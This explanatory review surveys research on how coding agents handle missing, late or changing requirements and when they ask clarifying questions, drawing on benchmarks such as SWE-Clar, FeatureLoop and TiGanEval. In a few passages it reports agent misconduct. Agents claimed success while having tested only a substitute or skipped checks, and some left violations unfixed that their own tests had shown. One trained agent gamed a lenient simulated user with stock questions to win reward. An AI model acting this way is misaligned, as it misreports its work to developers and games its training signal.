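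A fuller opening request could have prevented some of the first kind of correction but little of the second. The study doesn't show how common each kind is. The 7.2% covers missed intent, but the study groups changed goals with steps the developer had always planned to request later, under the much larger category of adjustments.

It is often unclear from a developer's messages whether they had a requirement in mind from the start or formed it after seeing the agent's work. A developer who asks for a blue button after seeing a grey one may have wanted blue all along, or may have had no opinion until the grey one appeared.

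Requirements also change from one session to the next. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examined 34 tasks that developers worked on over several sessions. Of the 40 later sessions, 33 introduced substantive changes to the requirements. The researchers also assigned roles to these later sessions. Adding new behaviour made up 36.8% of the roles, modifying or replacing an earlier requirement 27.6%, and clarifying a condition or constraint 18.4%. Only 11.9% were purely carrying out, confirming or continuing what the developer had already specified.

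### How much code a late requirement undoes

A late requirement may force the agent to throw away finished code. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues measured this in *Requirements After the First Edit* (2026), using 3,553 sessions from the SWE-chat dataset. According to *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), a summary of the study, the researchers replayed the recorded edits to reconstruct the code as it stood when each new requirement arrived. They then counted how many lines of the agent's earlier code disappeared over the next five edits. For comparison, they made the same count from other points in the same session that had a similar amount of code but no new requirement.

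An average of 57.5 lines of code disappeared after a new requirement, compared with 29.4 at the other points, a ratio of 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). Most of the lost code had seemed settled, since 74% of the lines had survived at least three earlier edits.

"Roughly double" is a reasonable summary, but the evidence for it is not very strong. With a stricter method of matching the comparison points, the ratio fell to 1.66, and the interval (0.97 to 2.71) just included 1, which would mean no difference. The count also includes lines that were only moved or reformatted. In a validation check, only 40% of the lines it flagged were genuine cases. If that share is the same for both groups, the ratio still holds, but the real difference is about 11 lines, not 28.

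Developers also request some of the deletions. Among the late requirements whose type the researchers could determine, 9.5% were to replace something and 9.2% were to remove something. Those tasks require deleting old code, even if the agent would never have written it had the request come earlier.

Jiang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test the effect of stating a requirement earlier, because comparing different moments in a session doesn't show that effect. Agents worked on 25 small tasks in two rounds. Some received an extra constraint at the start, and others received it only in the second round.

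| When the agent received the constraint | Lines reworked in round two | Final tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1 | 95.0% |
| In round two | 9.3 | 92.9% |

The difference in round two is almost inevitable, because agents that already had the constraint had nothing left to change. Total rework over both rounds is more informative, and it did not always increase when the constraint came late. For one of the two models it was 4.4 lines lower, which *The 2× Rework Tax* attributes to the model doing more than necessary when it had the constraint from the start.

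A second experiment tested whether it helps to warn the agent that another constraint is coming. The warning made a difference of about a sixth of a line (interval −0.56 to 1.06), so any benefit on tasks of this size was probably no more than about a line. Pipeline Mag's *Requirements After the First Edit Cost Coding Agents Double* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that final test results were also close, at 92.7% and 93.8%.

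The warning's failure isn't surprising. The agent knew that something would change but not what, so it had no particular reason to write the code differently. This experiment didn't test more specific warnings, such as "we may need to support other currencies", which give the agent something to prepare for.

Late requirements in this sense appeared in 18–22% of the sessions that began without earlier work. This share is much lower than the 56% of opening instructions that Liu and colleagues found incomplete, partly because a missing requirement doesn't count as late if the developer supplies it before the agent edits any code.

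### Adding requirements in stages

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* that agents did better when requirements arrived in stages than when they were all stated at the start, even though late requirements can cause rework. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, contains 61 tasks based on feature requests in public projects. In one task, for the drawing program Excalidraw, the user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape.

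Twelve models attempted every task under three conditions: with all the requirements given at once, with the requirements given in stages, and with the requirements given in stages along with reports of anything that didn't work. The final requirements and tests were the same in all three, and a task counted as a success only if everything worked, including what the program could already do.

| How the requirements arrived | All 12 models | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
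|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 40.3% | 59.0% | 27.9% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| In stages, with failure reports | 64.1% | 72.1% | 63.9% |

All 12 models did better when they received the requirements in stages, and better still with failure reports. Some of the improvement may come from the extra turns, because a model that received everything at once had only one session to deliver the result, while the staged versions gave it several turns. A fairer comparison would have given models that received everything at once the same number of turns, perhaps with a simple instruction to check the work again.

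The result also doesn't show that developers benefit from not knowing what they want. A developer who has worked out every requirement in advance can still give them to the agent one at a time, much as two of the professionals observed by Huang, Reyna and colleagues did with their long plans.

When a request contained information that the agent couldn't have had earlier, the agent implemented the new behaviour in its first response 77.3% of the time. Misunderstanding late requirements was therefore not the usual cause of rework.

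Repairing failures was much harder. When a stage failed its tests after the first response, the agent received a report and had up to two attempts to fix the stage. Only 15.4% of these stages became fully correct, a strict standard that requires everything requested so far to work at the same time. Even when an agent repaired one requirement, another was still broken or unfinished 20.9% of the time.

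Agents also damaged earlier work. When the researchers retested requirements that had passed at an earlier stage, 11.4% failed. A developer who checks only the newest feature won't notice these failures.

The agents often didn't notice either. In 75.3% of the runs that ended in failure, the agent had skipped a relevant check of what the user would do, or had tested a substitute. For example, an agent might confirm that a new internal routine works while the live program still uses the old one.

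With failure reports, the average task needed 2.35 corrections on top of 2.27 new requests, and the models used 47.2% more tokens per run. The number of new requests was similar for every model, but corrections ranged from fewer than two per task to about four, so the effort and money a developer spends when specifying gradually depend heavily on the agent.

### When a new requirement replaces an old one

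Requirements in FeatureLoop only accumulate, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when developers change their minds. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated that problem by giving agents different histories that ended in the same requirements. The agents saw the whole history before they began and always started from the same code, so they had no half-finished work to deal with.

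One task concerned a program that looks up passwords and other secrets. The program must report an error if a required secret is missing, and return a default value or nothing if an optional one is missing. In one version of the task, the user stated both rules. In another, the user first asked for the program's old behaviour, then explicitly replaced that request with the two rules. An agent that had succeeded on the first version kept the old behaviour for required secrets in the second.

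The average success rate was 78.8% for the direct version and 78.7% across four alternative histories. But of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, 35 failed with at least one of the alternatives.

Each case had four chances to fail, so if the failures were independent, a failure rate of about 10% for each history would be enough to produce this result (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%). Agents also vary when they repeat the same task, so some of the 35 failures are probably due to chance. Since the average over five tasks did not change, the study gives little reason to think that a change of mind confuses agents much when they read about it before starting.

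An interruption partway through the work seems much more disruptive. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saved an agent's work in the middle of a task and continued it twice, once normally and once after a relevant change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of normal continuations but only 24.79% of the changed ones.

Most of those changes were events such as edits by other people, expired tool sessions and outdated test results, not new requirements. But one group of scenarios revealed a previously hidden constraint or fact, and in that group 13 of the 17 systems never succeeded in both continuations. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in both 16.2% of the time. The scoring was demanding, since the agent also had to preserve any earlier work that was still valid. Even so, when a developer remembers a constraint while the agent is working, a quick message may not be enough.

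### Discovery or postponed work?

Whether gradual specification is sensible depends partly on whether the developer could have stated the requirement earlier. The two accounts of the study by Jiang and colleagues disagree about this. *The 2× Rework Tax* says developers could have stated most late requirements but didn't, while Pipeline Mag says those requirements didn't exist until the developer saw the code.

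Jiang and colleagues attributed 82.1% of late requirements to the developer's preference, 16.0% to seeing the implementation and 1.9% to outside events. Developers may have had these preferences from the beginning, or they may have formed them while watching the program take shape and not said so. Developers could therefore have discovered anywhere from 16% to 98% of the late requirements by seeing the implementation.

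The timing doesn't narrow this down. Pipeline Mag reports that 54% of the requirements arrived in the second half of a session and suggests that no specification could plausibly have caught them. But about half would arrive then if they came at random times, and a developer may mention something late that was obvious from the start.

Only 10.7% of the late requirements contradicted an earlier instruction. The rest were consistent with what the developer had said but did not follow from it. The agent would probably have discovered some of these if it had asked questions before starting.

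In FeatureLoop, Feng and colleagues classified 147 groups of later requirements, which gives some idea of how much an agent could anticipate without asking. Earlier requests pointed toward 42 of them, but only 16 were specific enough for the agent to implement early at little risk. Another 85 depended on information or a discovery that wasn't available before. The researchers designed these tasks, so the proportions may not match those in real projects.

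Writing more requirements at the start can also lock in a wrong one. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes the development of a grading system with AI. On the third day, the agent finished a report for students to use in meetings about their grades. The report matched the specification and passed its tests, but the specification required a checkbox for each grading criterion, and the students needed readable feedback instead.

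The paper distinguishes knowable requirements, which a team can settle before building, from discoverable ones, which the team finds by using the program. It counts legal compliance and the structure of the data as knowable. The report looks like an example of a discoverable requirement, although someone might have caught the mistake earlier by asking what the meetings were for.

Specifying requirements gradually makes most sense when they are hard to judge in advance and easy to change later. A developer can reasonably wait to see a screen before choosing its layout. Leaving the data structure open is riskier, because the agent will build other features on its first guess, and changing it later could break them all. If the developer already knows a requirement, waiting saves only the few seconds needed to write it down, unless the task is so large that the agent does better in stages.

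## Freelance projects in which the agent may question the client first

A client who left out a requirement can still supply it in time if the agent asks. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much asking helps on 100 projects adapted from jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each original job had paid at least $4,000.

The coding agent receives an incomplete request and a folder of starting files. It can't write any code yet, but it can read the files and question a simulated client, a language model with access to the complete requirements. The agent may ask any number of questions and decides when to stop. It then has to finish the project without further help.

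Another model, called the supervisor, checks the client's replies before the agent sees them. It returned the client's replies for revision on 561 of 4,418 questions. The client's first draft was wrong in 53.5% of those cases, and the final reply was still wrong in 10.4%.

GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from conversations between the real clients and their freelancers, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency. The researchers replaced business records and outside accounts with synthetic data and local services, so agents could build and test everything on one machine.

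### Building the software and explaining it

When the agent's questions to the client end, the researchers start two separate runs from the same conversation. In one, the agent builds the software, and the project passes only if the software passes every automatic acceptance test. In the other, the agent writes no code and answers questions about what the software should do, three to seven per project and 512 in total. A judge model gives full credit for a correct answer, half for an incomplete one and none for a wrong one.

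The answers help show why a project failed. If the agent explains a requirement correctly but its software violates it, the agent probably learned enough from the conversation and made the mistake while coding. If it can't explain the requirement either, it probably misunderstood it or never learned it.

The runs are separate because a question can reveal a requirement. In an example from Li and colleagues, the agent is asked which cancellations qualify for a refund. An agent that had never considered refunds would learn from the question that only some cancellations qualify, and could then add that rule to the software.

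### What asking recovers

GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the projects, and the other eight models completed between 39% and 63%. Each figure has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

To measure the cost of missing information, the researchers gave two cheap models the same 100 projects under three conditions.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna: projects passed | GPT-5.6 Luna: score on requirement questions | GLM-5.3 Flash: projects passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: score on requirement questions |
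|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request, with no chance to ask | 6% | 41.4% | 5% | 35.1% |
| The incomplete request and the client's answers | 49% | 71.8% | 39% | 73.2% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 93.1% | 71% | 96.2% |

Missing information lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 69 percentage points and GLM-5.3 Flash's by 66. Asking the client questions recovered 43 and 34 of those points. The models didn't recover the other 26 and 32 because their questions didn't bring out everything they needed. Even with complete requirements, they failed 25% and 29% of the projects, mostly because of implementation errors, although they also misunderstood a few of the requirements.

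(These are differences between totals. A model may pass a project on one attempt and fail it on another, so the figures don't sort individual projects exactly.)

The 6% understates how much GPT-5.6 Luna got right without asking questions, because a single unmet requirement fails a whole project. It satisfied 37.5% of the individual requirements using only the request, the files and its own guesses, and 82.7% after asking. Projects had about five requirements each, so if failures were independent, it would have completed only 39% of projects after asking (0.827⁵). The actual figure was higher because failures tended to occur in the same projects.

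The size of the gap also depends on what the requests left out. The tests depend on how the program is started and on the format of its inputs and outputs, which the agent is instructed to ask about. A human client may not care what a data field is called, but a program that uses the wrong name fails the test. The agent therefore probably lost some points over such details even where it had understood what the client wanted.

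### Where information still got lost

By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Agents could work out some of the rest from the files or from partial answers. GPT-6 Astra still scored 87.5% on the requirement questions, which also cover requirements stated in the original request.

The simulated client's rules partly explain the low rate of disclosure. If an agent asks for the whole specification, the client has to ask which part the agent wants to discuss, whereas a human client might simply forward a document. The supervisor also rejects replies that volunteer a lot of unrelated information.

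Agents sometimes misunderstood requirements that the client had stated in full. Across the nine models, 2.8% to 6.4% of answers about these requirements were wrong, and another 2.4% to 14.9% were incomplete. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest rate of incomplete answers, but only 3.0% of its answers were wrong.

Sometimes the agent understood the requirement but still got the code wrong. In one project, malformed historical data had to produce an error, while a valid but empty history had to produce an empty result. GPT-5.6 Luna explained this requirement correctly. But its program first converted the input into a list, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty list, so the program returned an empty result instead of an error.

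Mistakes like this make up a larger share of failures for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, than for GPT-5.6 Luna. Astra's software failed 11.1% of the 512 requirements, and Astra had explained about two-thirds of those failed requirements correctly in the other run. Luna's software failed 18.2%, and Luna had explained only a third of those correctly. Asking the client better questions would therefore probably help Luna more. The two-thirds figure may be too high, though, because being asked about a requirement can make an agent think of something it overlooked while coding.

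### Do agents ask without being told to?

SWE-Clar instructs the agent to question the client, so it doesn't show whether agents would do so on their own. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Ambig-SWE* (2025; presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026), using 500 real bug reports and feature requests. GPT-4o shortened each one, leaving out much of the detail. Agents received either the full or the shortened version, and could question a simulated user who had the full one.

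The models almost never asked questions without explicit instructions to do so. The researchers then tried prompts that encouraged questions to varying degrees. The mildest said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Shortened requests with no question: mild prompt | Strong prompt | Full requests with a needless question: mild prompt | Strong prompt |
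|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Encouragement made Claude Sonnet 4 better at recognising when it needed to ask. It made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen. The study counted only questions in the agent's first three turns.

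When the researchers required agents to ask questions, every model used the answers to solve more of the shortened requests. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full versions.

Newer models also miss most of what they should ask about. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with three to five gaps or contradictions that only a person could resolve. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had complete information, but only 9.4% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 67.3% to 1.3%.

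Those falls are steep partly because the researchers chose tasks that agents could almost never pass by guessing, and one unresolved gap was enough to fail. The share of gaps the agents asked about is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 34.6% of them, and GPT-5.4 asked about 27.0%.

*CONTRA* found a similar pattern in experiments with short programming problems. When GPT-5.5 could either ask a question or write the program, 59% of its questions mattered, but it asked only 15% of the questions it should have. Two agent programs running the same small model, Qwen3.8-27B, asked even fewer of these, 6% for Claude Code and 8% for OpenHands. OpenHands also asked a needless question in response to 32.5% of the complete requests, compared with 5% for Claude Code.

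The latest models may ask somewhat more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarification question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Coding agents may behave differently, and not every case called for a question.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

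### When to ask

Li and colleagues also tried letting agents ask questions while they were coding, instead of asking them all first. The share of projects completed fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Their scores on the requirement questions also fell, by 12.8 and 22.3 points. The researchers suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's newer answers. Alternatively, agents may ask too little when they can start coding straight away.

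In the FeatureLoop benchmark, agents did better when requirements arrived in stages. That seems to conflict with the findings here, but the benchmark's simulated user supplied each requirement without being asked, so the agent didn't have to notice that anything was missing.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task and gave it to the agent at a set point, whether or not the agent asked for it. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means what the agent had to deliver, and "input" which data to use. Both rows come from tasks in which agents used outside tools.

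| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

An agent that learned the goal early did almost as well as one that had it from the start. An agent that learned it 30% of the way through lost about three-quarters of the benefit, presumably because it had already built on a wrong guess.

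Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the midpoint does more harm than never asking, but their results for code repair don't support this. Agents that learned of a missing constraint after 90% of the work succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% when they never learned of it. The samples are small, with as few as five combinations of model and task for one type of information.

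Agents tended to ask questions late when left to decide for themselves. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent can also ask too early, because some gaps become visible only after it has explored the project or database. On database tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the request. So it makes sense for an agent to read the project before asking and to ask before writing code, as SWE-Clar's standard procedure allows. Exploring first also spares the user some questions. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models usually looked through the code and then asked roughly four questions. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, did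 so immediately and asked roughly six, including some that the code could have answered.

### What questions cost the user

The 4,418 questions in SWE-Clar average about five per project if they all come from the main comparison of nine models. If GPT-5.6 Luna asked that many and a real client took five minutes to answer each, the client would spend 25 minutes per project, or a little under an hour for each additional project completed (25 ÷ 0.43). That is little time to spend on a job worth $4,000. For a small edit that an agent can redo in seconds, even one question may take more time than a wrong guess.

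Asking more questions doesn't reliably help. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that success levelled off as the number of questions rose, while users could answer a smaller share of them. They trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask better questions before a separate agent tried to fix the problem. The training rewarded four things:

- asking for something the request doesn't already say
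- asking about the particular problem instead of using a stock question
- asking for something the user is likely to know
- asking for the kinds of information most closely linked to success, especially error messages

They tested it on 250 incomplete problem reports.

| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
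| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI solved only three more problems than GPT-5, which could easily be chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions. One report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. GPT-5 asked for the intermediate typesetting code and asked how that code represented the spaces, which few users could explain. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output.

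Even so, only about 37% of each model's questions were about information that the full report contained and the shortened one left out. Real users could probably answer more, since they may know things they didn't write down. Asking for information users can't supply seems to hurt the agent's results considerably. Without the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4% of the problems, barely more than when it asked no questions.

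Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask questions, with a reward for each useful one and a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about when it needs help.

An agent can avoid interrupting the user by guessing and listing its guesses afterwards. *CONTRA* includes an add-on for Claude Code that does this. In a demonstration, Claude Code was asked to "Add Brotli decoding support" (Brotli is a way of compressing web pages) and reported that the work was done. The add-on flagged that the feature needed a newer version of a software library than the project required, and listed four other decisions the developer might want to check.

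In a test on 40 small tasks, the add-on listed 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from Claude Code's own reports. The developer can answer in their own time but has more to read. Correcting a wrong guess also means changing finished code.

### How realistic is the client?

A simulated client replies at once, never tires of questions and knows every requirement, whereas a real one may take days to reply, forget a detail or contradict an earlier message. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user in Ambig-SWE may be more cooperative than real users, and the same is true of SWE-Clar.

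An overly helpful simulated user can also teach an agent bad habits. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user responded by revealing the next hidden detail. The agent earned high rewards in training but did badly on tasks that needed precise questions. The researchers then trained with a stricter simulated user.

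Making the simulated user less patient may not solve the problem either. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training with users who might end the conversation early gave no clear advantage when the model later met impatient users. The trained models also stopped too soon when they could choose how many questions to ask.

Real clients don't supply all their requirements at once. Li and colleagues looked at when the original Upwork clients first mentioned requirements that were missing from their requests. On average, 69% came up in the first quarter of the recorded conversation and the rest later. The simulated client had the final list of requirements from the beginning, including any the real client had not yet thought of. In this respect the benchmark probably overstates what early questions can achieve. But real clients also volunteer information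 and comment on early versions, which the simulated client can't do.

Eight of the 14 researchers behind SWE-Clar work for Upwork, which has a commercial interest in how well agents do freelance work. The company could profit from selling agents' work or from showing that clients still need its freelancers, so it isn't clear which result it would prefer. The tasks and tests are public, but the original conversations are private, so outsiders can't check whether the requirements match what the clients asked for.

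The models' roles in the benchmark are another possible source of bias. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first, also extracted the requirements and helped to write the tests. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client, the supervisor and the judge. The three-way comparison is less likely to be biased than the ranking, because it compares each model with itself on the same projects and only the acceptance tests decide which projects pass.

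## Tasks whose requirements the user does not fully know

Asking the client a question helps only if the client knows the answer, as Li and colleagues' simulated client did. When a real developer doesn't know, the agent could sometimes find the missing facts in the project itself.

The analysis of 100 SWE-chat sessions by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how often this happens. In 56% of the sessions, the opening instructions were incomplete. For these sessions, annotators read the later messages, ignoring replies such as "continue", and judged whether the agent could have worked out each new requirement before the developer stated it. They thought it could for 52% of the new requirements.

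The agent could not necessarily have known half of the missing requirements at the start, because the annotators counted anything visible in the session before each requirement came up, including errors that the agent's own work had produced. They also knew how each session turned out, which can make a requirement look more predictable than it was. The share was only about 11% by the stricter standard that Feng and colleagues applied to FeatureLoop.

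### A retry that charges customers twice

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an online checkout that keeps timing out. The user asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again", which would make sense if a timeout meant the payment had failed, but the request logs show that most timed-out payments went through and only the reply was lost.

Suppose a customer buys shoes for $80. The shop sends the charge and the payment company takes the money, but its reply never arrives. The retry module sends the charge again, the payment company takes another $80, and this time the reply arrives. The shop records one successful order, but the customer has paid $160. The module does what the user asked, and it would pass a test that only checked whether timed-out orders eventually complete.

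The user surely doesn't want to charge anyone twice but is missing a fact about the system, so asking how many times to retry or how long to wait wouldn't reveal the problem. An agent that reads the payment records before writing the module can find the original charge and complete the order without charging the customer again.

### The problem in symbols

Let R be the set of true requirements, r₁ to rₙ. Each one is a check that gives 1 if the project satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. For a project in state x, the outcome is the product of all the checks:

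U(x; R) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

If any requirement is not met, the outcome is 0. In the checkout example, r₁ could be the requirement that timed-out orders get completed, and r₂ could be the requirement that each order is charged only once. The retry module satisfies r₁ but not r₂, so the outcome is 1 × 0 = 0.

The user's understanding of the requirements R in round k, written R̃ₖ, is partial and may be mistaken. The first instruction states R̃₀. The agent's estimate of R at step t, written R̂ₜ, starts from that instruction and can approach R in two ways.

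One way to improve the estimate is for the user to correct it after something has gone wrong. The agent delivers its work, and the user notices a consequence, such as a customer being charged twice. The user then revises R̃ₖ to R̃ₖ₊₁ and passes the correction to the agent in the next instruction.

The other way is for the agent to improve R̂ₜ by reading the project and running experiments. It can do this at any time, including before the first delivery.

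An agent that follows instructions literally takes what the user has stated so far as its estimate of R, the full set of requirements. Liu and colleagues define *outcome alignment* as the ability to satisfy all of R while the stated requirements are still incomplete. This definition treats R as fixed before the agent starts, so it leaves out preferences that users form only when they see the result.

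### Sixty-four tasks with missing requirements

Liu and colleagues built the benchmark TiGanEval to measure this ability. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as running a machine-learning experiment. Every task has five true requirements. The opening instruction covers none of them in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can discover all five from the code, records of past runs or its own experiments.

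The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to convert fully specified tasks into ones whose requirements the user does not fully know. The model decided what the project's owner would plausibly know, removed anything from the project that stated a missing rule outright, and left evidence from which an agent could infer the rule. Human experts then reviewed every task, checking among other things that the evidence allowed only one correct behaviour.

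In one task, the owner, Marek, wants a program that checks every night whether a company's services still match a saved baseline, which describes how they should be set up. The program should give the duty operator a list of differences each morning, and Marek a compliance figure for his Monday review. Marek mentions that an old script reported every service as changed because the settings had come back in a different order. That covers one of the five requirements. He doesn't mention the other four:

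- A problem that continues for several nights must keep a single row in the records.
- A problem that clears and later returns must get a new row.
- The compliance figure must count the services in the baseline.
- Deleting a baseline must also delete the records that belong to it.

The agent can work these out from four recorded runs of the program, a README file and a shared code file.

An agent can submit up to four times per task. If a submission fails, GPT-5.6 Terra, which plays the owner, receives a description of one visible consequence of the failure and asks the agent to fix it. The agent can also ask the owner questions. If the owner doesn't know the answer, it says so and tells the agent to find it in the project.

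Each model worked under three conditions. In the literal condition, the researchers told it to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification and add nothing. In the evidence condition, they told it that the owner might be mistaken or have incomplete information, and to investigate before delivering. The full condition used the same prompt as the evidence condition, but the instruction stated all five requirements and the model could submit only once.

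### How many tasks the models completed

The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each of the eight frontier models met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Evidence, first submission | Evidence, up to four submissions | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
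| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo v2.6 Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |

At the first submission, the models' task completion rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since one missed requirement fails the whole task. Kimi K3 met 68.8% of the individual requirements at its first submission but completed only 21.9% of the tasks. The share of individual requirements that the models met fell by 23 to 43 points.

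Every model met more of the requirements at the first submission when it treated the instruction as evidence rather than following it literally, with gains of 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points. The increase in completed tasks was smaller, ranging from 1.5 points for GLM-5.3 Flash to 18.8 for Kimi K3.

The models in the literal condition didn't behave entirely literally. The opening instructions covered only about 14% of the requirements on average, but the models met between 26% and 50%. Some models probably ignored the instruction not to infer anything. Ordinary good programming also satisfies some unstated requirements, as Yang and colleagues found when they measured models' defaults. So an agent that did nothing beyond the request would probably have done worse.

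The literal and evidence conditions also don't show how agents normally behave, because most developers neither forbid an agent from inferring requirements nor warn it that they may be wrong about their own project.

(Liu and colleagues also tested four small open models. The best of them completed only 15.6% of the tasks with the full instruction, so their results reveal little about missing requirements.)

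### Feedback and planning

Even with four submissions, the models completed 16 to 47 percentage points fewer tasks than they did with the full instruction. The design makes it hard for feedback alone to close that gap. The agent receives at most three reports before its last submission, and each covers one requirement. In 89% of tasks, the opening instruction leaves out four or five requirements, so the agent has to work out at least one without a report.

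The models also often failed to fix problems the owner reported. They fixed 45% by the next submission and another 15% by the one after that. They left the other 40% unfixed in both, although the same models met 84% of the corresponding requirements when the full instruction included them.

A bug report describes only what the owner saw, which can be much narrower than the rule the program must follow. In one task, the owner reported that a program hadn't released a network connection after a response ended. The full instruction required the program to close each response exactly once, whether it finished, failed or was abandoned halfway, and never to read from it afterwards. An agent that fixes only the reported case leaves the others broken.

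Feedback worked much better on the software tasks than on the research tasks. After four submissions, Kimi K3, MiMo v2.6 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed between 82.5% and 85% of the software tasks, 7.5 to 12.5 percentage points below their results with the full instruction. No model exceeded 29.2% on the research tasks. Liu and colleagues point out that a missed software requirement often shows up when the agent runs the program. A missed research requirement, such as a control group or a limit on the number of measurements, causes no error, so the agent has to find it by reading the records.

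For coding, then, the finding that feedback doesn't close the gap is too pessimistic about the three best models. But the owner can give each round of feedback only after running into a fault in delivered work, and in the checkout example, some customers have already paid twice by then.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether planning would help. Three models first investigated the project without access to the editing tools, wrote a plan and then carried it out. GPT-5.6 Luna completed as many tasks as it had without planning, while Kimi K3 completed three fewer and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash two fewer. These differences could be due to chance. But the share of individual requirements that DeepSeek met fell by 11.3 percentage points, far more than its results varied between repeated runs.

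The agents often stopped exploring too early and wrote a plan that covered only part of the task. In the second phase, they were prompted to carry out that plan, with little encouragement to reconsider it. No developer reviewed the plan either. A review might catch some mistakes, but an owner who thinks timed-out payments have failed would probably approve a plan to send them again.

### What went wrong in 100 failures

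To find out why agents failed, the researchers examined 100 unsuccessful attempts from the evidence condition and gave each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent used a rule of its own in place of the one the project documents | 25 |
| The agent got stuck in a loop, ran out of room for its context or broke down in another way | 24 |
| The agent's own test run showed the violation, but it never fixed it | 21 |
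| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have revealed the requirement | 5 |
| A repair broke a requirement that the agent had already met | 4 |

The small models account for 14 of the 24 breakdowns. In 72 of the 100 attempts, the agent mishandled evidence about the requirements. Only ten attempts failed mainly because the agent took the owner too literally and acted on the owner's mistaken belief. More often, the agent had the relevant evidence but did not use it.

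The models used the same evidence differently in Marek's task. GPT-5.6 Luna met one requirement with its first submission. Marek then complained that the same problem appeared in several open rows. Luna rechecked the recorded runs and adopted the record-keeping rules in the shared code file, which fixed the duplicates and also met a requirement that Marek hadn't mentioned. After two more reports, Luna met all five requirements.

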